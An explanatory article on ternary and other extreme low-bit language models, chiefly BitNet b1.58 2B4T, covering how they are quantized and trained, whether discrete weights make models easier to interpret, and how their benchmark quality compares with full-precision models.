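# Ternary and other extreme low-bit language models: are discrete weights easier to interpret?

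## How a ternary language model computes

In a ternary language model, nearly every weight, or learned number, takes one of three values: -1, 0 or +1. Ordinary models store each weight as a 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point number, which is called full precision. Restricting a network's numbers to a small set of values is called quantization, and engineers first quantized models this far to save memory and energy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with binary weights (-1 or +1) in *BitNet*. Four months later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) added zero in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* and named the result BitNet b1.58. The main example below is BitNet b1.58 2B4T, an open model from Microsoft Research with about two billion weights. It performs close to full-precision models of its size.

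Ternary weights are also relevant to interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network represents and how it reaches its outputs. A matrix of -1, 0 and +1 looks more like a wiring diagram than a matrix of long decimals does, because each weight adds its input, subtracts it or leaves it out. But many of the model's numbers are not ternary, and how far the resemblance holds depends on which ones are.

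### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums, multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Training sets the weights, while the sums, called activations, change with every input. A neuron passes its weighted sum through a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

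Nielsen, Galke and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *When are 1.58 bits enough?*, describe a ternary network small enough to read in full. It computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two neurons are enough, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ - x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ - x₁), with the output h₁ + h₂. If both inputs are 1, the subtractions cancel and the output is 0. If only one is 1, one neuron gives 1 and the other gives 0, so the output is 1. But in the paper's experiments, ternary networks with two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. One with eight hidden neurons learned it perfectly. Its first layer had four non-zero weights, and it gave zero weight to two irrelevant inputs that the researchers had added as noise.

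A language model does this on a much larger scale. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. Each token's vector starts its residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *BitNet* documentation, described there as similar to BitNet b1.58 2B4T, has 30 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per token.

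Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position, and scores earlier positions by multiplying the current query with their keys. The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one. The layer then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), treats each position separately and contains 6,912 neurons. After the last layer, an output head scores each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from these scores.

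### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a quotation is still open". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the activations, and the residual stream extends further in that direction the more strongly the property holds. A circuit is a set of neurons or channels, along with the weights between them, that carries out a given behaviour. The two exclusive-or neurons and their weights form a complete circuit.

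Features need not line up with neurons. A space of 2,560 dimensions can hold at most 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another. For example, if three features share a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each active feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of -0.5 on the other two. When only one feature is active, a ReLU sets these false readings to zero, so superposition works well as long as few features are active together. A neuron in such a network may respond to several unrelated things.

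Researchers usually separate superposed features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then try to name each feature by looking at which texts activate it. Superposition and sparse autoencoders both concern activations, whereas ternary rounding acts on weights.

### From latent weights to ternary weights

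BitNet replaces the ordinary matrix multiplications inside each layer with a module named BitLinear. During training, BitLinear keeps a high-precision number behind every ternary weight. This is the latent weight, and the model computes the ternary weight from it afresh at each step. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet*, the journal version of the work, give the rule for a matrix W of latent weights:

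1. Take the mean absolute value of all the latent weights in the matrix. This is the scale, β.
2. Divide every latent weight by β (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).
3. Round each result to the nearest integer.
4. Clip anything above +1 to +1 and anything below -1 to -1.

The ternary matrix is T = RoundClip(W / (β + ε), -1, +1), and the layer's output on an input x is βTx. Because rounding switches at one half, the rule is equivalent to a threshold, which is how *TerMeZO* (Sifaou, Katti and colleagues, 2026) presents it. A latent weight above half the mean absolute value becomes +1, one below minus half that value becomes -1, and everything between becomes 0. The threshold scales with the weights, so doubling every latent weight in a matrix leaves the ternary pattern unchanged, and whether a given weight becomes zero depends on the size of all the others.

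In this example, a matrix has two rows of four latent weights. Their absolute values sum to 3.45, so the scale is 3.45 / 8 = 0.431. The input is (3, 5, -2, 4).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Latent weights | (0.8, -0.1, -0.5, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.6, -0.9, 0.3) |
| Divided by 0.431 | (1.86, -0.23, -1.16, 0.46) | (0.12, 1.39, -2.09, 0.70) |
| Ternary weights | (1, 0, -1, 0) | (0, 1, -1, 1) |
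| Integer sum | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 |
| Rescaled by 0.431 | 2.16 | 4.74 |
| Output of the latent weights | 3.7 | 6.15 |

The integer sums save energy because they need only addition and subtraction. After rescaling, the first output is 42% below what the latent weights would give and the second is 23% below. No single scale could close both gaps, because the ratio between the two outputs is 2.2 to 1 with ternary weights and about 1.7 to 1 at full precision. In the first row, shrinking 0.8 to 0.431 lowers the output by 1.11 and dropping the 0.2 lowers it by 0.8, while dropping the -0.1 raises it by 0.5.

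BitLinear also rounds its input, though far less coarsely. It finds the largest absolute value in each token's vector, scales the vector so that this value becomes 127, and rounds to whole numbers. The input (3, 5, -2, 4) becomes (76, 127, -51, 102). The two outputs, after scaling back, are 2.16 and 4.75, almost the same as before.

Whether the larger gap counts as an error depends on how the model was trained. If a model was trained with full-precision weights that were rounded afterwards, its later layers had adapted to receiving 3.7 and 6.15 but now receive 2.16 and 4.74, with further discrepancies at every layer. A natively trained ternary model uses ternary weights in its forward pass throughout training, so no layer ever received 3.7 or 6.15. Every prediction it made in training, and every correction to its weights, was based on the ternary outputs. Running the model on its latent weights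 would therefore depart from what it learned, so the latent matrix is not a more accurate version of the ternary one.

### Training through a rounding step

Networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, training calculates how the loss (a measure of prediction error) would change if the weight moved slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work through rounding, because a slight change in a latent weight usually leaves its ternary weight unchanged, so the exact gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

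The straight-through estimator is the standard workaround for this problem. The model rounds its weights in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training procedure applies the gradient calculated for the rounded weight directly to the latent weight, as if there had been no rounding. In the BitNet model code on Hugging Face, the backward step for the rounding function returns the incoming gradient unchanged.

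In the example above, suppose the loss would fall by 1 for every unit increase in the first output. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.01, the first latent row moves by 0.01 times the input, to (0.83, -0.05, -0.52, 0.24). The scale rises to 0.436 and the threshold to 0.218. The fourth latent weight, formerly 0.2, is now above the threshold, so the ternary row becomes (1, 0, -1, 1). The integer sum rises from 5 to 9 and the output from 2.16 to 3.93. The second row has not changed, but its output also rises, from 4.74 to 4.80, because the two rows share a scale.

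With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step would not change any ternary weight. If the gradient stayed the same, the fourth weight would cross the threshold on the fifth step. Training needs latent weights because a ternary weight cannot move by 0.004, so small corrections would be lost without a high-precision number to accumulate them.

The estimator is biased. In the example, the gradient predicts that the larger step will raise the first output by 0.54, but it rises by 1.77. For the smaller step, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.054, but the output barely changes. Wang and colleagues identify the second case, where small updates leave the low-precision weights unchanged, as a main difficulty of training, and it is worst at the start. The simplest remedy they found was to use a higher learning rate than would work for a full-precision model.

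They also treat the size of a latent weight as a confidence score. In the example, 0.8 is far above the threshold of 0.216, so changing its ternary value would take sustained updates in one direction. A small update could flip 0.2, which is just below the threshold. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, lowers these scores and makes the ternary weights flip more often. Wang and colleagues therefore switch it off for the second half of training so that the ternary weights can settle. Sifaou and colleagues adapt finished models efficiently by updating only the latent weights closest to a threshold, because small updates would not flip the others.

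Once training ends, the model no longer uses the latent weights. Nielsen and colleagues point out that discarding them loses no precision, since every forward pass already used the rounded values. Only the ternary matrix and its scale remain, and many different latent matrices would yield the same pair. The size of a latent weight may hint at how firmly training settled on a value, but it affects the finished model's output only through its contribution to the scale. The latent weights of BitNet b1.58 2B4T are still available. Microsoft's model card for *bitnet-b1.58-2B-4T* lists them as a separate 16-bit "master" version, for training and fine-tuning only.

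### What is not ternary in BitNet b1.58 2B4T

The abstract of *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* describes every parameter of BitNet b1.58 as ternary, but the body of the paper notes that the embedding remains in full precision. The embedding is not the only exception. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture of the larger model, and the published code provides the details.

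| Part of the model | Numerical form | Fixed after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices (query, key, value, output) | Ternary | Yes |
| MLP matrices (gate, up, down) | Ternary | Yes |
| Scale of each ternary matrix | One floating-point number | Yes |
| Token embeddings and output head | Full precision | Yes |
| Normalisation gains | Full precision | Yes |
| Inputs to the ternary matrices | 8-bit integers, rescaled for each token | No |
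| Attention scores and proportions | Floating point | No |
| Residual stream | Floating point | No |

With the dimensions given earlier, the seven ternary matrices in a layer hold about 69 million weights. The 30 layers together hold 2.08 billion ternary weights, with 210 scales between them. The embedding table adds 328 million full-precision numbers. These are about 14% of the model's parameters but more than half of its stored size, because they take 0.66 GB at 16 bits each, while the ternary weights take 0.52 GB at 2 bits each. The total matches the 1.18 GB weight file in the repository of Microsoft's *bitnet-b1.58-2B-4T*. That file has no room for a second table, so the same one serves as both the input embedding and the output head. The full-precision share varies between models. Sifaou and colleagues count about 4 full-precision parameters for every 100 ternary ones in Falcon-E-3B,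 another ternary model.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave engineering reasons for these exceptions, without regard to which parts an interpreter would want to be simple. They didn't quantize the embeddings because a language model needs high-precision probabilities to choose its next token, and normalisation takes so little computation that quantizing it would save almost nothing.

Normalisation can give the connections in a ternary matrix more than three different strengths. Before each matrix, the model divides the incoming vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by its own learned gain. The strength of a connection is then the ternary weight times the matrix's scale times the channel's gain, so two weights of +1 in the same row can have different strengths. The signs and zeros of the matrix are preserved unless a gain is negative or zero. The division also makes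 the channels depend on each other, since a large value in one shrinks all the others.

Attention departs further from the ternary pattern. Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024) observe in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs* that 1-bit models quantize the projection layers but not the attention heads. The matrices that produce queries and keys are ternary, but each attention score is the product of two activation vectors, a query and a key, and contains no weights. The model has 20 query heads, which share 5 sets of keys and values, and the published code computes their softmax in 32-bit arithmetic.

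The neurons in the MLP are not simple switches either. Each one has two ternary rows, a gate row g and an "up" row u, and computes

h = ReLU(g·x)² × (u·x)

where x is the normalised input and the scales are left out. If the gate sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero. If it is positive, the neuron squares it and multiplies it by the second sum, so that doubling both sums makes the output eight times larger. The first BitNet b1.58 models used a smoother gated function, SwiGLU. Ma and colleagues chose squared ReLU for the 2B4T model partly because it may leave more activations at exactly zero.

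### Where "1.58 bits" comes from

One bit distinguishes two values and n bits distinguish 2ⁿ, so distinguishing three equally likely values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. BitNet b1.58 is named after this number. The looser label "1-bit model" covers both binary and ternary models.

Real storage formats use slightly more than 1.585 bits per weight. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) describes the usual packing. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of a byte, at 1.6 bits per weight. Software normally handles weights in blocks of 128, which don't divide evenly into fives, so each block takes 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. Microsoft's graphics-card software packs only four weights into a byte, at 2 bits each. Storage can average less than 1.585 bits per weight when the three values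 are not equally common, and in most of the ternary models that Georganas and colleagues measured, zeros were frequent enough to allow tighter packing. These figures cover only the ternary matrices. Averaged over every parameter in the released file, including embeddings, BitNet b1.58 2B4T takes about 3.9 bits per weight.

### Three ways to obtain a ternary model

The most direct way to produce a ternary model is native training, which starts from random latent weights and rounds them in every forward pass. BitNet b1.58 2B4T was trained this way on four trillion tokens of text. The nine TriLM models, which range from 99 million to 3.9 billion weights, were also trained natively. Any features and circuits in a natively trained model formed under the ternary constraint.

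Conversion starts with a trained full-precision model and continues training it with ternary rounding switched on. The old weights become the first latent weights, and further training adjusts them until the rounded network works. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *BitNet Distillation* that a model converted directly on a specific task loses a good deal of accuracy. In their fuller method, they add normalisation layers, train the model on 10 billion tokens of general text, and then train it to imitate the outputs and attention patterns of its full-precision counterpart. A converted model may inherit much of its internal organisation from the original, so a feature found in it is weak evidence about what ternary training produces by itself.

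Post-training rounding skips this retraining. The crudest form applies the rounding rule once to a finished model, so the gap in the worked example becomes a real error. When Wang and colleagues rounded a model of 6.7 billion weights to binary values this way, its accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing. More careful methods choose the rounded values to limit the loss of accuracy. The survey by Georganas and colleagues includes five models made with such methods, the CAT-Q versions of the Qwen3 family, which have up to 235 billion parameters.

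The term "quantization-aware training" can mean either of the first two routes, because both train the model with rounding in place. Published labels are also not always reliable. Ma and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter ternary version of Llama 3 as quantized after training, but the model's name, Llama3-8B-1.58-100B-tokens, suggests that it was trained on a further 100 billion tokens, which would make it a conversion.

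## The argument that ternary weights make a model easier to understand

The idea that coarse weights might make models easier to interpret is older than BitNet. Its supporters have argued for it mainly on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned with AI safety write, and they have had different mechanisms in mind.

### Who has voiced the hope

Am8ryllis (September 2022) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, attributing the difficulty of reading transformers to three properties. First, transformers have no well-defined state that passes from one token to the next. Second, their weights are continuous, so an analyst cannot treat them as logic even where they behave somewhat like it. Third, their matrices are dense, with nearly all weights non-zero, so every output depends a little on every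 input and the important connections are hard to pick out.

Am8ryllis proposed replacing the transformer with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single state. Its weights would take three values, with most of them zero, and its activations would take two. Each neuron would then add and subtract bits and compare the total with a threshold. Digital hardware does this with adders and comparators, so the whole model would become a network of logic gates. Standard software could simplify this network, and a SAT solver (a program that finds an input satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists) could answer questions about it. Am8ryllis also suspected that the simplified network would split into mostly independent modules, but called this only a vague intuition, and gave low odds both to producing such a model and to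 interpreting it.

Under this plan, reducing a model to gates depends on binary activations as much as on ternary weights, and BitNet b1.58 2B4T's activations are not binary. Am8ryllis was more cautious about the result in later comments (*All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies*), calling the logical form "differently difficult" and not clearly better. Am8ryllis has since built a small language model entirely from logic gates, and was still writing the tools to simplify and analyse it.

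A more modest version of the argument appeared in a 2024 LessWrong discussion of *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*. The user mtaran wrote that a collection of -1s, 0s and 1s can be much more straightforward to interpret than real numbers. Ternary weights would not be a complete solution, but they would "peel back one layer of complexity". Another user replied that they might make interpretation harder. If 10 of the 16 bits in an ordinary weight are useful, it would take about six ternary weights to replace it, and those six might be hard to find or might interact in unpredictable ways. (Six ternary weights have 729 combinations, somewhat fewer than the 1,024 of 10 bits.) mtaran answered that the paper reported equal performance with the same number of weights, so no extra weights were needed.

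In mid-2024 a third user, kromem, in *All of kromem's Comments + Replies*, connected ternary weights with superposition. Suppose a neuron serves two roles, one of which would work best with a weight of +0.9 on some input and the other with -0.3. Full-precision training can settle on +0.3, a compromise that suits neither. kromem expected ternary training to rule out many such compromises and so push the network to regroup its roles, until those sharing a neuron all work best when it adds, subtracts or ignores the same inputs. The comment offered no experiment, but cited as evidence that BitNet b1.58 predicted text slightly better than full-precision models with as many weights. A cleaner separation of roles would explain that result, but so would other benefits of training under a constraint. Ternary weights also don't force a regrouping, because the network could round the contested weight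 to zero and make up the loss with other neurons, which would spread each role more widely.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformer Networks* tests whether binary and ternary networks could be a more interpretable alternative to full-precision ones. It compares the algorithms that transformers of all three kinds learn for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face.

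### Six premises

The conclusion these arguments aim at is that a ternary language model is easier to interpret than a full-precision model that performs equally well. Spelled out, the case rests on six premises:

1. Ternary models are good enough to be worth interpreting.
2. An analyst can describe a ternary neuron exactly, because it only adds, subtracts or ignores its inputs.
3. Zeros remove connections, which leaves fewer paths to trace.
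4. Three values leave less room for superposition, so neurons and directions have cleaner meanings.
5. Discrete weights steer training toward discrete, readable algorithms.
6. The difficulty of interpretation lies in the weights rather than the activations.

Every version of the argument depends on the premise about quality. A weak model may be easy to understand only because it does little, and an explanation of it may not apply to the models people use. The argument also requires at least one of the four mechanisms (exact neurons, missing connections, reduced superposition, readable algorithms) to hold, and each additional one that holds increases the expected benefit.

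Exact neurons and missing connections simplify only the weights, so they support the argument only if the difficulty of understanding a model lies in the weights. An analyst may know for certain that a neuron adds channel 12 and subtracts channel 40, but if each channel mixes several features, the analyst still knows little about what the neuron detects. Reduced superposition would make the activations easier to read, and a simpler algorithm might too, so these two mechanisms could support the argument even if most of the difficulty lies in the activations. They are also more speculative, because they are predictions about what training will find, and the commenters on Am8ryllis's post already disagreed about whether low precision limits superposition at all.

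Another LessWrong user, Vaniver, replied to Am8ryllis with a more general objection. A model can only be as simple as its subject matter allows, and natural language is very complex. An architecture too simple to capture that complexity would predict text badly. Present models may still be far more complicated than language requires, so the objection doesn't rule out simpler ones. Vaniver was optimistic that simple changes to training could remove some of the excess complexity.

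### Five measures of interpretability

"Easier to interpret" can mean several things, and a ternary model could do well on one measure and badly on another. Researchers developed the five measures below on networks without ternary weights.

**Circuit size** is the most direct test of whether a model's wiring is simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used it at OpenAI to study weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces almost all weights to zero but leaves the rest at full precision. They wrote 20 small Python coding tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quote closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still reached a fixed loss when everything else was frozen at its average activation. They measured the circuit's size by counting its edges, the non-zero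 weights between the remaining parts. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The researchers call circuit size only a proxy, since a small circuit can still be hard to understand. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day.

A second measure asks what share of individual weights have **a short description that holds on unseen text**. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short Python function meant to pick out those places, for instance "the current token is *import* or *from*". To check a function, they restore the weight only where it applies and calculate

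recovery = 1 - (loss with the weight restored there - original loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere - original loss)

They repeat the calculation with the weight restored only where the function does not apply to get the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 - inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function applies cuts that rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only elsewhere cuts the rise to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75, provided the function applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version repeats the test on ten fresh samples. The sparse models they examined passed this version far more often than the dense ones.

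This test suits ternary models because zero is already a permitted value, so removing a weight (with the scale held fixed) gives another ternary network. But the description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The functions can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning may fail the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave weights that are exactly zero out of their rates. Otherwise, a ternary model would get credit for every zero, whether or not its other weights could be explained.

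**The quality of recovered features** is measured on activations instead. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, then measure how well short explanations fit its features, how well a few features predict a known property of the text, and how much the model's loss rises when the tool's reconstruction replaces the original activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows why one score is not enough. Forcing features to be either on or off raised their average interpretability, but it also raised the loss. The gain in interpretability disappeared when features that fired often counted more heavily in the average, because the binary versions had more features that were active very frequently and hard to explain. The paper suggests that mixed meanings removed from one place may reappear in another. The experiment made the features discrete, not the model's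 weights, but in a ternary model, complexity could similarly move from individual weights into combinations of neurons.

A stricter standard is **exact provability**. Suppose a model should pick the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Checking every input takes about 16.8 million runs (64⁴), but a proof that relies on how the model works can cover many inputs at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this idea to one-layer transformers without MLPs on a task of this kind. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and better understanding should allow a shorter proof, a higher minimum or both. If the minimum is far below the model's real accuracy, the explanation has missed something. The main obstacle was small deviations from the explained pattern, because the proof had to assume the worst case for each one and these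 errors added up. Ternary weights make exact arithmetic easier, but a proof stays long if the weights follow no pattern.

Finally, **description length** counts the bits needed to state an explanation. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a way to transmit activations and favors the shortest message when all else is equal. Using few active features usually shortens the message, but not always. A dictionary with a separate entry for every input would need only one active feature at a time, but it would be enormous and explain nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise measures an explanation's conciseness by the bits needed to describe its active features.

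On this measure ternary weights seem to have an advantage, since a list of them is about a tenth as long as a list of 16-bit weights. But the list for the 2.08 billion ternary weights in BitNet b1.58 2B4T still takes about 3.3 billion bits, and it doesn't explain how the model works. The advantage is also smaller for a small circuit. One MLP matrix in that model has 17.7 million positions, so specifying the position of a single connection takes about 24 bits. Its value takes another 16 bits at full precision but only one, for the sign, in a ternary matrix. Ternary weights therefore shorten the description by only 38%, from 40 bits to 25, because the position takes about 24 bits in both cases.

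### What a fair comparison must match

A model that predicts badly may have small circuits because it has learned little. Gao and colleagues found that making a network of fixed size sparser improved interpretability but harmed capability, so they compared models with similar pretraining loss. They also held the loss on each task fixed, because adding edges to a circuit can make it more accurate. If a ternary model had smaller circuits but a higher loss, a less capable full-precision model might have circuits just as small.

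Matching loss is not enough, because a developer can make up for coarse weights by using more of them. One commenter on Am8ryllis's post guessed that a highly quantized network might need 10,000 times as many. A wider network has more dimensions for its features, so it might need less superposition whatever values its weights take. In a related result, Gao and colleagues found that widening their models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. If a ternary model twice as wide as its rival had smaller circuits at the same loss, the cause might be its width rather than its ternary weights.

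Matching only the parameter count has the opposite weakness, because one model may be more capable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare one sparse model with a dense model of the same architecture, which controls for size but not necessarily for capability. The best evidence would come from two models that match in both size and loss. Where that is impossible, researchers can run one comparison at equal size and another at equal loss, and report the remaining difference in each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this trade-off in weight-sparse models, where larger models can have smaller circuits at similar performance or keep more capability at similar interpretability.

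Even comparing two well-matched models would not show which property of ternary weights caused a difference. Adding a full-precision model with the same share of zeros would help separate the effect of missing connections from that of discrete values, and adding a binary model would show the effect of discrete values without zeros. The models should also share their training text and activation function, since the squared ReLU in BitNet b1.58 2B4T may itself make activations sparser. The measuring tools also affect the scores. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the language model that wrote the descriptions, the share of weights that passed changed by up to about 30 percentage points, although the models kept the same order. To test whether ternary weights lead training to different features or algorithms, the ternary model should be natively trained rather than converted.

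## How close ternary models come to full-precision quality

A ternary model is worth interpreting only if it performs well enough for the explanation to matter. Researchers usually judge language models by perplexity and by accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexities are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

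### The first comparisons

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained binary models with 125 million to 30 billion weights and compared them with 16-bit transformers trained on the same text. At 6.7 billion weights, the binary model had a perplexity of 17.07 and the 16-bit model 15.19. On four language tasks, the binary model averaged 55.9% accuracy and the 16-bit model 57.8%, while guessing would give 43.8%. The gap in loss narrowed as the models grew. Rounding a model's weights after training gave far worse results. Even with two bits per weight, the better of the two rounding methods they tried gave a perplexity of 70.

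By early 2024, the quality gap between ternary and full-precision models had almost disappeared. Ma and colleagues trained ternary and 16-bit models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens and averaged each model's accuracy over seven tasks.

| Weights | Ternary perplexity | 16-bit perplexity | Ternary accuracy | 16-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.87 | 12.33 | 44.3% | 45.5% |
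| 1.3 billion | 11.29 | 11.25 | 45.4% | 46.2% |
| 3 billion | 9.91 | 10.04 | 50.2% | 49.7% |

The ternary model's lead at 3 billion weights is so small that a second training run might reverse it. The team also trained a 3-billion-weight ternary model on 2 trillion tokens, following the data recipe of StableLM-3B, then a leading open model of that size. The ternary model averaged 74.3% on five tasks, compared with 73.2% for StableLM-3B. But StableLM-3B's scores came from its technical report, so differences in testing could account for part of the gap.

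### BitNet b1.58 2B4T beside its competitors

Ma and colleagues compared BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, with five full-precision models of roughly similar size and ran all the tests themselves. The table shows four of the 16 benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), MMLU (academic subjects) and TriviaQA (factual recall).

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MMLU | TriviaQA | Mean of all 16 |
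|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 56.8 | 50.6 | 60.3 | 38.4 | 55.4 |
| **BitNet b1.58 2B4T** | 4 trillion | 58.4 | 38.4 | 53.2 | 33.6 | 54.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 45.1 | 28.0 | 49.2 | 46.0 | 49.9 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 34.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 38.2 | 31.1 | 45.6 | 37.6 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 31.2 | 37.2 | 39.9 | 23.5 | 45.6 |

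The last column is the average of the 16 published scores. The averages in the technical report are lower for all five full-precision models, by 5 points for MiniCPM, but BitNet comes second either way. MiniCPM's 4.4 on GSM8K is also suspiciously low for a model that programs well. The model may have answered in a format that the test did not recognise.

BitNet is a useful model for its size, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights because the models also differ in size and training data. BitNet should benefit from having 2.08 billion weights outside its embedding table, about 60% more than Qwen2.5 1.5B, while Qwen should benefit from training on 4.5 times as much text.

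On three benchmarks, BitNet averaged 55.0, while two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B that had been rounded to 4 bits averaged 52.2 and 51.2. But both 4-bit versions beat BitNet on MMLU by more than 4 points.

BitNet averaged 60.7 on 11 benchmarks, much higher than earlier ternary models. Ternary conversions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3 8B averaged 50.8 and 49.8, despite having over three times as many weights. OLMo-Bitnet 1B, which was trained with ternary weights from the start, averaged 32.2, so training this way does not guarantee a good model.

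### The larger models of 2026

In July 2026, the company PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 27B, which it derived from the full-precision model Qwen3.6-27B. The model card, *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, compares the two models.

| Skill | Full precision | Ternary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 1.9 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 2.8 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 6.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.2 | 77.0 | 6.2 |
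| Instruction following | 78.5 | 71.8 | 6.7 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 7.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.1 | 80.5 | 4.6 |

PrismML describes this as keeping 95% of the original's intelligence. The loss looks larger when measured by points missed, which rise by almost a third, from an average of 14.9 to 19.5. The small loss in mathematics is partly a ceiling effect, because the original scores 99.4 on one of the four tests. On AIME 2026, a harder competition test, the score falls from 93.3 to 87.5. A conventional 4-bit version of the same model averages 85.0, almost the same as full precision, so the loss comes from going well below 4 bits.

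PrismML doesn't explain in the model card how it made Ternary Bonsai's weights ternary, so the model may be a conversion or a more careful kind of post-training rounding. It is ternary in places where BitNet b1.58 2B4T is not, including the embeddings and the output head. But it has a separate scale for every 128 weights, about 213 million in total, compared with 210 in BitNet b1.58 2B4T. Two weights of +1 in the same row can therefore have different strengths even before normalisation.

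PrismML also makes smaller versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. According to a daily.dev summary of the launch, the 8-billion version averages 75.5, behind Qwen3 8B but ahead of other models of comparable size.

OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, trained the BitCPM-CANN family on Huawei chips. *BitCPM-CANN-3B* reports scores on 11 benchmarks for all four sizes and for full-precision MiniCPM4 models of the same sizes.

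| Weights | Full precision | Ternary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.7 | 52.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 billion | 65.3 | 63.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 billion | 74.4 | 72.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion | 81.3 | 77.8 | 3.5 |

The early BitNet papers suggested that the quality loss from coarse weights shrinks as models get larger, but in OpenBMB's models it grows again above 1 billion parameters. OpenBMB trained these models with ternary rounding, then distilled them by training them to imitate another model. It is unclear from the model card whether the first stage started from random weights or from MiniCPM4, so the models could be native or converted.

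DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) is a ternary reasoning model with 20 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks and uses only about 1 billion weights. The copy of DeepGrove's description in *Maple Preview oQ8e* lists 24 layers and 256 experts, of which 8 are active. DeepGrove reports that the model solves problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and competes with larger models. It compares Maple with other companies' models rather than with a full-precision Maple, so the results don't show how ternary weights affect the model's quality. DeepGrove designed Maple for small devices from the start, which is consistent with native ternary training but doesn't establish it. In *Onyx-maple-preview-2bit*, wabibito reports that every row of the released 16-bit matrices contains only zero, one positive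 value and its negative.

### Conversion and how far it moves the weights

Developers have a practical reason to convert models instead of training them natively. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split a fixed budget of 100 billion training tokens between full-precision and low-bit training. For a model with 125 million weights, the best split was about 90% full-precision training followed by 10% low-bit training. This split beat native training at every precision they tried in that experiment, including ternary. If larger models behave the same way, interpretability researchers will have few natively trained ternary models to study.

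Converting Llama 3 8B to ternary weights by their method lowered its average accuracy on five tasks from 74.6% to 69.0% and raised its perplexity from 6.15 to 8.6. An earlier conversion reached 65.6% with over three times as much training. In their experiments, models with 3-bit and 4-bit weights recovered nearly all their accuracy after about 10 billion tokens. Models at 2 bits and below stopped improving at around 30 billion tokens without catching up, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

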